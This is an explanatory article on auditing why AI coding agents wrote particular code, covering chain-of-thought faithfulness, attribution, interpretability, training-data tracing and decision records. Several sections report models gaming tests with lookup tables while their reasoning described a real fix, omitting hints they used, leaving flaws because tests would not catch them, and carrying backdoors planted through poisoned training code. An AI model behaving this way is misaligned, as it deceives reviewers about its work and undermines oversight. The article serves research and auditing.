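Young tested whether 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would acknowledge hints given with 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

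Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. The second kind is closer to what an agent sees in a coding session, where it keeps rereading its own earlier messages and code.

These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young also tried a keyword search, with three other models voting on the unclear cases, and the overall rate rose to 82.6%. For hints from a supposed expert, it rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, probably because a keyword search can count any mention of the professor, even if nothing in the reasoning indicates that the model relied on him. The ranking of the models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first by this method but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge.

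DeepSeek-R1's rate was higher in Young's study (74.8%) than in the Anthropic study (39%), but this does not show that models have become more faithful. The studies used different judging criteria, and Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention.

### The lookup-table experiment

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) gave a model a faulty program and some tests, and asked it to fix the program. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and rewarded it for passing these tests. They kept other tests hidden to check whether it had really fixed the program.

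As a shortcut, the model often wrote a lookup table that listed each visible test input with its expected output. Such a program passes every visible test but fails on almost anything else. In the main experiment, with Google's small Gemma 3 4B model, the pass rate on visible tests approached 100%, while the rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%.

After standard training, the reasoning almost never contained the lookup table. In one example, the faulty program was supposed to check whether one grid of symbols appeared inside another. The model's reasoning listed generic problems, such as the handling of empty lists, and recommended comparing parts of the grids, but its answer was a lookup table. Someone who read only the reasoning would have expected a real fix.

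Jia and colleagues set three requirements for faithful reasoning, where P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer:

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning largely determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty, H(A | C), is low.
- **Completeness:** once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

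The reasoning in the grid example fails the first two standards. Nobody could predict the table from remarks about empty lists, and the table's contents came directly from the tests in the prompt. Completeness is a very demanding standard for ordinary code, though, because a thirty-line edit depends on many details of the surrounding files that no readable explanation would repeat.

The researchers then tried four changes to the training meant to make the answer depend more on the reasoning. They changed only how the model learned from the rewards.

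| Change | What it does during learning | Lookup table more often in the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Update mask | Stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt | Yes |
| Gradient mask | Lets the answer draw on the prompt, but doesn't reinforce that direct connection | No |
| CoT gradient | Lets only the reasoning part of the text directly shape the model's updates | Yes, most consistently |
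| FACT | Disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt | Yes |

None of the four changes stopped the model from writing lookup tables, and its hidden-test results stayed poor. The changes only made the shortcut easier to notice. The same pattern appeared with a 12-billion-parameter version of the model.

The main measure of openness was also easy to satisfy, since it counted a shortcut as stated if lookup code appeared in the reasoning, even if the model never described it as cheating. In this experiment, a reviewer could find the same lookup table in the finished program without reading the reasoning. Honest reasoning would matter more for a shortcut that leaves no obvious sign in the code, such as choosing a number because an existing test expects it.

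The experiment shows that training on test results alone can produce a model whose code does something different from what its reasoning describes. It doesn't establish how often commercial coding agents hide shortcuts, because the models were small, wrote one program at a time, and had a strong incentive to cheat from their training.

Model developers can also reward faithful reasoning directly. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded reasoning that helped a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question. This raised the second model's score by 35 points when the change was a planted cue, but by only 2 points for more general changes to the question. The gains also didn't carry over to cues that argued against an answer instead of for it, so a model that has learned to report one kind of influence may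 still omit others.

### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the hint?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that affected an answer, so it may leave out the hint and still describe part of the real process.

Researchers took reasoning that a model had written with a hint present and gave it back to the model with the original question, but without the hint. The model still became more likely to choose the hinted answer. The reasoning had therefore carried some of the hint's influence, even where it never mentioned the hint, perhaps by emphasising points in favour of that answer.

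The researchers also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it reached almost 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, repeated sampling barely raised that chance for these three models. The automatic judge in these tests recognised acknowledgments poorly, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Two of the paper's other comparisons held up when the researchers used only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

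This is a good answer to the claim that reasoning plays no part in the model's output whenever it omits a hint. It is less useful to a maintainer who wants to know where a number came from. He has only one saved chain of thought instead of sixteen, and if it leaves out the source, he can't learn the source from it, whether the explanation is unfaithful or only incomplete.

### Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

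*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more favourable view of models' explanations. It argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour in similar cases. If a model says that a patient's age decided its diagnosis, an observer should be able to predict when a different age would change the diagnosis.

They asked 18 models for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted the first model's decision in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

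gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%, because 5 of the 20 percentage points of error are gone. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had made the same decision, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

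But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it chose to swerve.

The finding describes averages across simple decisions, and the same percentages may not apply to code. It supports treating explanations as evidence, but a maintainer with one explanation of one edit doesn't know whether that explanation is one of the misleading ones.

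### Hard tasks and false beliefs about code

Another argument for relying on written reasoning is that it may reveal more when the task is hard. A model can answer an easy question without writing anything down, so any reasoning it does write may have little to do with the answer. For a task with many dependent steps, it may need to write out intermediate results and read them back, so the text would contain some of the work that produced the answer. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models tend to write out their reasoning on such tasks.

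One study tested whether a model's written reasoning helps explain its coding mistakes. Four open-weight models each attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems. A language model extracted an average of 191 claims from the reasoning in each attempt, covering the existing code, the requirements or a possible fix. An agent then checked the claims against the original project and the documentation, and found that at least 9.6% were false.

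The researchers traced 127 of the 188 failed patches to at least one false claim. They then replayed the attempts to just before the agent submitted its work, corrected one claim and asked for a revision. The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 cases, or 89%. Only 21 of these corrections made the whole patch pass. The rest often failed because the patch had other defects.

In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a method to check some settings and claimed that the program would call it automatically. The program checked only its top-level settings, so the method never ran. A reviewer who read that claim could have found the problem by checking the loading code.

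The replays don't fully prove that the false claims caused the defects, because correcting a claim also directs the agent's attention and might lead it to fix a defect that had another cause. A false claim by itself is a poor warning sign, since 96.7% of successful attempts contained at least one. Many false claims did no harm because the agent corrected itself later or the patch didn't depend on them. In the failed attempts, only about one false claim in 26 was linked to a defect.

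A model's reasoning and its code can also differ in correctness. In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models from late 2024 and early 2025. They found errors in 18.5% of the programs whose reasoning was correct, mainly because the model hadn't followed its own steps. They also found faulty reasoning in 11.9% of the cases where the program was correct.

The written reasoning can still give a reviewer good reason to act on problems that tests miss. Wang and colleagues describe a patch that passed its tests despite a flaw. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had identified the flaw but left it in place because, it wrote, "tests won't check".

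Written reasoning is useful mainly because it contains claims about the code that people can check. These claims are worth checking even if the reasoning is unfaithful, because a false belief about the program should be corrected whether or not it caused the edit. The argument that hard tasks require a model to reason in writing applies less to small choices. A model may need several written steps to work out how to prevent duplicate charges, but it can pick a retry limit without mentioning it. If the reasoning doesn't mention an influence, that is therefore only weak evidence that the influence was absent.

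### What developers can see

Wang and colleagues used only open-weight models because commercial models typically don't expose their full reasoning. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) notes that the reasoning of OpenAI's models isn't publicly available. Many products show developers only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

A summary of the model's reasoning can omit details from the full version. If the full reasoning includes a constant in another file and the summary contains only "choosing a sensible limit", the developer loses the one detail she could have checked. Engineers who turn to the reasoning when code goes wrong may find only the summary.

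Young's results suggest that the text meant for users can omit much of what the reasoning contains. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned an influential hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answer did so in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 93% of cases and the final answer in none. Summaries of the reasoning could omit more or less than these final answers did.

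Even the full text of a model's reasoning may not show why it chose the code. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning less useful for detecting what the model is doing.

Anyone examining a saved session needs to know whether it contains the model's full reasoning, a summary or neither. If a reason is missing from a summary, that is even weaker evidence that the model didn't use it than if it were missing from the full reasoning.

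### Where did the 3 come from?

Suppose the payments session includes the full reasoning, and just before the edit the model wrote that `payments/client.py` already allows three attempts, so `retry.py` should match. The maintainer can check whether `client.py` allowed three attempts at the time, and can use the action log to check whether the agent had opened it. If both are true, the explanation is plausible, and he has a reason to look at `client.py` before he changes the limit.

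He still doesn't know whether the constant caused the choice. To test this, he could restore the project and the session to the moment before the model began this reasoning, change the constant to 4 wherever the agent had read it, and let the agent continue. An erasure test would delete the constant instead. He would need to repeat his test perhaps ten times with each value, because a model can give different outputs and explanations for the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

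If the agent usually chose 4 when the constant was 4, and 3 when it was 3, the constant would clearly influence its choice. If it chose 3 every time, the stated reason would look doubtful. Even a clear result would show only how the model tends to behave in this situation, not what happened in the original run. The test also requires the same model version, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

If the reasoning doesn't mention the number, the maintainer can't conclude that `client.py` had no effect or that the model chose it at random.

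The reasoning could be more useful on the larger question of duplicate charges. If the model wrote that lost confirmations were rare enough to ignore, the reviewer would know to check that assumption against the shop's payment records.

### Asking the model a month later

A maintainer without the saved reasoning may open a new session and ask, "Why did you set the retry limit to 3?" The model has only the question and whatever files the harness gives it, and it may not be the model that wrote the code. It can still produce a sensible answer from the code, and the word "you" in the question makes that answer look as if the model remembers its original reason.

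| Text | What the model had to work from | What the maintainer can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the edit | The request, the files read so far and the earlier conversation | Finding possible causes to test and assumptions to check |
| Answer later in the same session | The conversation so far, including the finished edit | Locating relevant files or messages |
| Answer in a new session | The question and the files as they are now | Understanding the current code |

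Reopening the old session is better because the model then also receives the saved conversation, but its answer is still a post-hoc explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that such explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and that a model may give a misleading reason by agreeing with the user or making something up. The advantage that Mayne and colleagues found in models' own explanations may help the same model describe how it usually decides, but it can't provide a record of one past decision.

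In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) planted hints in questions to 11 models. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hints in 20.7% of trials, a figure that also counts trials in which the hint hadn't changed the answer. When Mehta asked later in the same conversation whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4% of trials. He concludes that the models had deliberately left the hints out.

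That conclusion is too strong. The hint was still in the conversation when the models answered the second question, so they could have noticed it only then. Mehta acknowledges that they may have said yes because he asked. In a separate test, he told models to look for hints in questions that contained none, and they reported one in 68.2% of trials. His figures also conflict. One table lists 317 trials in which a model followed a hint and later denied noticing it, but the reported rates of agreement imply only about 33 denials.

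If the maintainer asks whether the constant in `client.py` influenced the choice, a "yes" is therefore weak evidence that it did. Asking several times would show whether the model's explanation changes, but a consistent explanation could still be wrong, because the model may give the same plausible reason every time. He would do better to ask which parts of the project depend on the limit being 3. The model can answer that from the files in its context, and he can check each item in the code.

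## Can the model's internals or training data explain the code?

An investigator who can run the model behind the payments fix, or look inside it, can check more than what it wrote about the number 3. She can measure which parts of the prompt affected the output, examine the numbers the model computes as it works, or search the training data for similar code. Researchers have tried all three methods on code, but mostly with small models and short tasks. Their results don't yet give an auditor a dependable way to explain a single edit by a commercial coding agent.

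### Measuring influence with gradients

Input attribution gives each part of a prompt a score for its influence on the output. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. One way to score a token is to calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when those numbers change slightly.

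Suppose an embedding had two numbers instead of the thousands in a real model. Raising the first number for the word "duplicate" by 0.01 raises the model's score for the output token `3` by 0.003, a rate of 0.3. Raising the second by 0.01 raises the score by 0.004, a rate of 0.4. The size of the gradient is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Software can calculate all these rates at once, but it needs the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training.

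In *Code Gradients*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2024) made an early attempt to link requirements to generated code this way. They split each request into separate requirements and calculated the gradient for every pair of input and output tokens. They kept each input token's largest value, then combined these values into one score per requirement. In the version that worked best, a requirement's score was the highest value of any of its tokens. They expected the code to miss the lowest-scoring requirement, so they told the model to rewrite the code and pay close attention to that requirement.

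In the opening example, the CodeLlama model had to write a function that generates a six-character string with at least one number and a repeated character. The code didn't ensure that the string contained a number, and that requirement had the lowest score. The rewritten code met all three requirements.

The payments fix shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the developer had asked the agent to stop the duplicate charges and keep the log format, and the gradients were as follows.

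| Word in the request | Gradient for `MAX_RETRIES` | Gradient for `3` | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| duplicate | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| charges | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| log | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| format | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The first requirement scores 0.5 and the second 0.2, so the method would increase the model's attention to the log format. But the edit left the log format alone and failed to stop the duplicate charges, even though the words "duplicate charges" strongly influenced the code.

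North and colleagues tested the method on 164 short Python problems. For comparison, they had each model rewrite its code with attention to a randomly chosen requirement.

| Model | Solved at first attempt | After rewriting, lowest-scoring requirement | After rewriting, random requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder 1B | 3.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| WizardCoder 3B | 13.4% | 15.9% | 14.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42.7% | 43.9% | 39.6% |
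| CodeLlama 13B | 43.3% | 43.9% | 43.3% |

Each problem accounts for 0.6 percentage points, so the gains are one to four problems per model. Rewriting also broke some correct programs. In one case, a model told to concentrate on "the first k elements" of a list added those elements to the total twice. When the researchers asked for rewrites only of code that had failed its tests, choosing at random did at least as well as choosing by lowest score in three of the four models.

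North and colleagues call the results preliminary. They counted how many programs passed after rewriting, which doesn't establish how often the lowest-scoring requirement was the one the code had missed. They also point out that the method can't work on a model available only through an API, which returns the model's output but gives no access to its weights.

### Removing parts of the prompt

An erasure test can also give each part of the prompt a score. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) does this for models that turn building rules into Python scripts. The score for a word is

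score = log P(script | whole rule) − log P(script | rule without the word)

A positive score means the word made the script more likely. If deleting the constant in `client.py` lowered the probability of the retry limit from 0.6 to 0.2, the score would be ln 0.6 − ln 0.2 ≈ 1.1. This calculation needs the model's probabilities, which vendors don't always provide.

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, which scores how much each part of a prompt contributes to a model's output. The parts are whole instructions or blocks of code, because developers don't think in single tokens. FeatureSHAP runs the model with different parts removed and measures how similar each output is to the one from the full prompt. Each part's score is its Shapley value, which is its average contribution to that similarity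 over every order in which the parts could be added. The method needs only the model's output, so it works on closed models.

Suppose a prompt has parts A and B. The similarity to the original output is 1.0 with both parts, 0.7 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.1 with neither. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.65. B adds 0.2 or 0.3, so its value is 0.25.

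The number of combinations doubles with each added part. Eight parts need 256 runs, and the 20 files that the payments agent read would need more than a million. FeatureSHAP can estimate the values from a sample of combinations, but each agent run is still much slower and more expensive than a request for one function.

FeatureSHAP scores each part of a prompt by how much the model's output changes without it. To test it, Vitale and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to each prompt, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves. On code generation, the sentence received an average score between 0.010 and 0.029, depending on the model, compared with 0.161 to 0.180 when they assigned scores at random. But the researchers kept only the cases in which the sentence left the output exactly the same, so a low score was close to guaranteed. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether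 the scores for the real parts of a prompt are right.

They also surveyed 37 people and judged faithfulness by asking whether participants agreed that the most strongly highlighted parts were the most important. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this measures plausibility instead, because the participants couldn't know what had influenced the model.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text generation. Comparing outputs by similarity also has the same weakness as in Tracybot, because the score would hardly change if the limit went from 3 to 30.

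### How stable are the scores?

Attribution scores used to support an audit should stay stable under small changes to the prompt and predict what happens when someone removes the high-scoring parts. Recent tests of both properties are only partly encouraging, and many used ordinary text instead of code.

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) checked gradient-based scores by removing tokens. Two of their new methods beat established ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Some gradient scores therefore reflect the effect of removing tokens better than others, so an auditor would need to know which method produced a score.

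Repetition is a bigger problem for coding sessions. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of prompts. Scores based on removal ranked the parts consistently, but they split the credit between copies of the same information. An agent may read a constant in `client.py`, repeat it in its reasoning and then open the file again. Removing one copy might change nothing, and the constant would seem unimportant even if it had determined the limit, so an auditor would have to change every copy at once.

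*Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2025) presents CodeQ, a method for finding a small set of tokens in the prompt that is enough to produce a code model's prediction. CodeQ starts with an empty prompt and repeatedly adds the token that most increases the prediction's probability. A small Python model relied far more on indentation and punctuation than on logic such as conditions. The tokens it relied on also overlapped little with those developers considered important, averaging 0.074 on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical).

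The explanation could be right despite the low overlap, since the model may have depended on indentation. But the researchers had to train the model further to handle incomplete prompts, so they explained a slightly different model from the original. The model also had only 110 million parameters, so the finding may not apply to the much larger models in today's coding agents.

An auditor without access to a closed model may not be able to explain its code by analysing an open one, because two models can give the same answer based on different parts of the input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared models on yes-or-no reading questions. Every pair of models agreed less about which sentences mattered than about the answers. The median agreement score was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. If an open model also chose 3 retries, it could easily have done so because of a different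 file.

### Looking for features inside the model

Attribution scores relate a model's input to its output. Other researchers study the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing a prompt. Activations are hard to interpret because models use the same numbers to represent many concepts. For example, one number might rise for Python code, academic citations and Korean text.

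A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It is a second, smaller network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Its training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

where λ sets how strongly the training favours a short list. Ideally, each feature then stands for one concept, and researchers look for its meaning in the text that activates it.

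In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for features related to correct code in Gemma-2-2b, a small open-weight model from Google. They used 1,000 simple Python problems and recorded the model's activations just before it began each answer. One feature tended to be stronger before answers that failed their tests. As a predictor of incorrect code, it had a precision of 0.703, a recall of 0.985 and an F1 of 0.821. Tahimic and Cheng call this reliable and suggest using the feature to alert reviewers.

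The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because the model solved only 29.9% of the problems. Flagging every answer as wrong would give a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.824. The feature does no better, and its figures imply that it flagged about 98% of all answers. Its AUROC, which takes account of this, was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. F1 rose to 0.986 when the researchers made the model's output more random, probably because almost every program then failed.

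Their interventions provide better evidence about causes. In activation steering, researchers add a feature to the model's activations as it works:

new activations = old activations + α × feature direction

Steering the model toward a feature associated with correct code fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. For every 1,000 problems, that would be about 28 programs fixed and 44 broken. Tahimic and Cheng propose steering only when an error detector flags an answer, but a detector that flags 98% of answers would prevent very little of this breakage.

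They also altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce this feature. This broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% when they removed an unrelated feature. The model often wrote only comments or nothing at all. The feature therefore matters for writing code, but the experiment doesn't show that it represents correctness.

Features may also depend on details that don't affect what a program does, such as variable names. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) grouped code models' activations into concepts, then renamed the variables in the code. The average overlap between the old and new groups was about 0.67, where 1 would mean no change. The paper describes this as robust, but an auditor might not, because the program's behaviour stayed the same.

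An attribution graph is an attempt to explain how the model got from the request to a line of code, which a single feature can't do. It traces how features in one layer influence features in later layers and finally the output. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses such graphs to infer whether generated code is correct. The method replaces part of the model with a simpler approximation and treats the results of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, as fixed. A graph of the payments fix might show that the constant in `client.py` contributed to the 3, but not why the model drew on that file instead of another.

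All of this requires access to activations, which vendors of closed models generally don't share. Researchers at OpenAI, which made GPT-4, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the model's activations (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). They released autoencoders for open-source models, but these can't show an outsider what happened inside GPT-4.

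### Tracing code to training data

The 3 may have come from code in the model's training data rather than from the prompt. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without certain files and check whether it still produces 3, but this takes far too much compute for a large model. Other methods need less compute and estimate each file's influence from gradients recorded during training, but companies rarely keep those gradients.

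*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, which looks for similar code instead. It deals with backdoors, in which an attacker publishes code that teaches a model to write something unsafe when it sees a particular trigger. In one example, the trigger is a comment about processing a template by "calling the secure method". The model then fills a web page template in a way that could let an attacker run code on the server.

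After somebody reports such a completion, CodeTracer searches the data used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task. It has three stages:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the prompt and the unsafe code and writes a structured description of the behaviour, including disguised versions of the same code.
2. A smaller model turns the unsafe code and every function in the training files into lists of numbers and compares them. Each file gets the score of its most similar function, and CodeTracer keeps the 500 highest-scoring files.
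3. GPT-4.1 compares each of these files with the description and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Scoring each file by only its most similar function makes it harder to hide unsafe code in a long file. If a file's three functions score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the file scores 0.9, whereas averaging would give 0.47.

The researchers collected 1,080,606 Python files from GitHub, but their main tests used only 80,000 of them plus 20 poisoned files, or 140 for an attack that needs several versions of each example. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* describes the poisoned files as going into the full collection. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. It took under 48 seconds and cost $0.33 per completion. It also worked in a separate test with 8 million clean files.

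It wrongly flagged 25 to 72 clean files in each main test, which is less than 0.1% of the 80,000 but often more than the number of poisoned files. In the tests with 20 planted files, only about 22% to 44% of the flagged files were poisoned. A company could read all the flagged files in a day or two, or delete them, but it would need more evidence before accusing anyone of planting a backdoor.

The strongest evidence for CodeTracer comes from removing the files it flagged. The attacks worked in 17% to 89% of attempts before the removal and in 3% or fewer afterwards. The flagged files therefore included the cause, but the result doesn't show how much any one file contributed, because CodeTracer measures similarity, not influence.

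Help Net Security notes that the three unsafe patterns in the study are common in ordinary code. For example, programmers often write `verify=False`, which turns off a security check on web connections, for convenience. The low rate of false alarms is therefore weak evidence unless the clean files included enough code like this. A "clean" file, written without harmful intent, could also have helped teach the model to use these patterns.

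The article also notes that GPT-4.1 both writes the description and judges the files, so the same error could affect both stages. Gao and colleagues partly address this concern by reporting good results with several other models, including Llama 3.1, for one of the three patterns.

The retry limit would be much harder to trace than a backdoor. Nobody planted it, and a large collection of code may contain thousands of retry functions with a limit of 3. CodeTracer's second stage could find 500 similar ones, but it would not show which of them, if any, had influenced the model.

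### What an auditor could use today

What an auditor can try depends mostly on who controls the model.

| Model behind the agent | What the auditor can try | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, available through an API | Change or remove parts of the saved session and run it again | Many runs, and the vendor may have withdrawn the version |
| Open-weight | The same, plus gradients, internal features and steering | Little evidence that these methods work on long agent sessions |
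| Fine-tuned by the company itself | The same methods its access to the weights allows, plus a search of the fine-tuning data | The search suits distinctive code, not common choices |

For most companies, that leaves repeated runs like the test of the constant in `client.py`. The auditor needs the complete session, including the contents of every file the agent read. She should also choose in advance which changes to test, because the model's output varies and, with 20 files, a few will seem to matter by chance.

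A company that fine-tunes its own code completion model could use a tool like CodeTracer to search its fine-tuning data after finding a suspicious completion. It would have to keep the exact files it used for fine-tuning. The search wouldn't cover the original model's training data, which the company probably never had.

Suppose the auditor's runs show convincingly that the agent took the 3 from `client.py`. She opens that file and finds that its limit applies to attempts to connect to the bank's server, before any money moves. Repeating a connection attempt is harmless, but repeating a payment can charge a customer twice. The runs were useful because they helped her find a bad reason for the agent's limit. If the limit in `client.py` had applied to payments, she would still have to find out whether three was a sound choice in that file.

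## What should be recorded while the code is being written?

An auditor might need dozens of runs to show that the agent tends to take the value 3 from `client.py`. On the day of the edit, the developer could have asked about the number, checked the answer and written it down in a few minutes. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, calls this kind of gap intent debt, which covers goals, constraints and reasons that a team never wrote down or did not keep up to date.

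### Intent debt

Storey discusses intent debt alongside two better-known problems. Technical debt is messy or hurried code that becomes hard to change. Cognitive debt is a team's loss of shared understanding of how its system works. A team can have clean code and still have serious cognitive and intent debt.

She saw this happen to a student team on her entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking the team's product in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code at first, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions, and they hadn't written the reasons down.

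A team can clean up messy code years later because the code is still there. Storey argues that the reasons for a decision are easiest to capture when people make it, and that recovering them later can be difficult or impossible. The finished `retry.py` contains a 3 but doesn't show the options that the developer and the agent dropped.

Programmers neglected to write down their reasons long before AI, but someone who writes code by hand has to think about what it is for, and often leaves hints in the names and structure. A developer who accepts an agent's code can skip that thinking, so there may be no human reason to recover. Missing reasons can also mislead later agents. If a manager asks next year for fewer failed payments, an agent that finds the limit but not the reason for it may raise it to 5 again.

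Storey proposes a conceptual model of the problem, based on her teaching and other people's research. She doesn't measure how much intent debt teams have or how much it harms them. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which adopts her model, describes research on the loss of understanding as growing fast but still fragmented.

### A decision record for the retry limit

A decision record is a short document that states what a team decided, why, and which options it rejected. Developers often keep these records as text files next to the code, so reviewers see both together. A common layout has five fields: context, options, outcome, consequences and status.

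The developer could have written the following record before she merged the payments fix. The last column shows which entries the agent could fill in from the session and which need a person.

| Field | Entry | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Customers report that the shop sometimes charges their cards twice. `retry.py` resends a failed payment request up to 5 times without checking whether the bank has already taken the money. | The agent, from the request and the file |
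| Options | (a) Keep 5 retries. (b) Cut the limit to 3. (c) Before each retry, ask the bank whether the charge went through. | The agent, for options that came up in the session; a person, for any others |
| Outcome | Option (b), as a stopgap. Our payment records show that requests that fail after three retries almost never succeed on the fourth. Option (c) has to wait until the bank gives us access to its lookup service. | The agent, for what changed; a person, for the reasons |
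| Consequences | Duplicate charges will be rarer but won't stop, so support staff must keep refunding them. A few payments that would have succeeded on a later retry will now fail. | The agent, for a draft of the technical effects; a person, to check them and add the effects on the business |
| Status | Accepted by the payments developer on 12 May 2026. Replace as soon as option (c) is possible. | A person |

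The developer might well discover the flaw in the fix while writing this, because filling in the consequences means asking what happens when the bank's confirmation gets lost. If she merges the change anyway, the maintainer will at least know that the limit was a stopgap.

An agent could fill in all five fields within seconds, including the reasons, and Tracybot can already export part of such a record from a saved conversation. But an agent that has never seen the shop's payment records can only make a plausible guess at the reason for the limit. Storey warns that AI-written documentation can give a team the appearance of understanding without actual understanding. A team that lets an agent draft its records should therefore mark which entries a person has confirmed.

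A decision record is worth the effort when a later maintainer might reasonably undo the choice, or when the team knowingly left a problem in place, as it did here. Most edits, such as renaming a variable, don't need one.

Storey also counts tests as records of intent if people write them to express a purpose. The lost-confirmation test would record the shop's goal as clearly as a document would.

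### What each step of the log should hold

A decision record covers one choice that somebody considered important. An investigator may also need details that nobody thought important at the time, and she depends on the action log for those. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) proposes fields to log for each step. The table fills them in for the edit in the payments session, which was the 21st of the agent's 22 tool calls.

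| Field | Entry for step 21 |
|---|---|
| Actor | The coding agent, with its model version and session number |
| Inputs | The developer's request; the exact versions of `retry.py` and `client.py` that the agent had read |
| Intended action | Cut the retry limit to match `client.py` |
| Tool request | Replace lines 41 to 70 of `payments/retry.py` with the new text |
| Tool response | Edit succeeded |
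| Resulting state | Hash of the new `retry.py` |
| Check | None at this step; the existing tests passed at step 22 |
| Final status | Completed |

The log should record exact file versions because files change. If it only names `client.py`, the maintainer will open the current file, where the limit may be different.

Software produced the tool response, the hash and the test result, so they are observations. The intended action is the model's account, so it is an interpretation. Jarmak recommends storing the two as different types of entry, since a reader who finds both under a general heading like "message" may mistake an interpretation for a fact.

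"Selected tool A" is Jarmak's example of a poor record of a decision. It contains the outcome but leaves out the alternatives, the constraints and the evidence available at the time. Suppose the payments log contained only "Selected: lower the retry limit". That entry would fit several different histories, and the maintainer should respond differently to each:

- The agent never thought of checking for an existing charge. The maintainer can add the check.
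- The agent considered the check but found no way to ask the bank. The maintainer has to find out whether the bank now offers one.
- The developer had told the agent not to change how the shop communicates with the bank. The maintainer should talk to her before he changes anything.

A log can preserve rejected alternatives only if the agent or the developer put them into words, and agents often don't. In 199 of Jarmak's own agent sessions, the agents never named the two tools they used most in their written reasoning. They also said 65 times that they intended to find references to a piece of code, but never used the tool built for that. This is a good reason to record the intended action and the tool request in separate fields, so that a reader can see when they differ.

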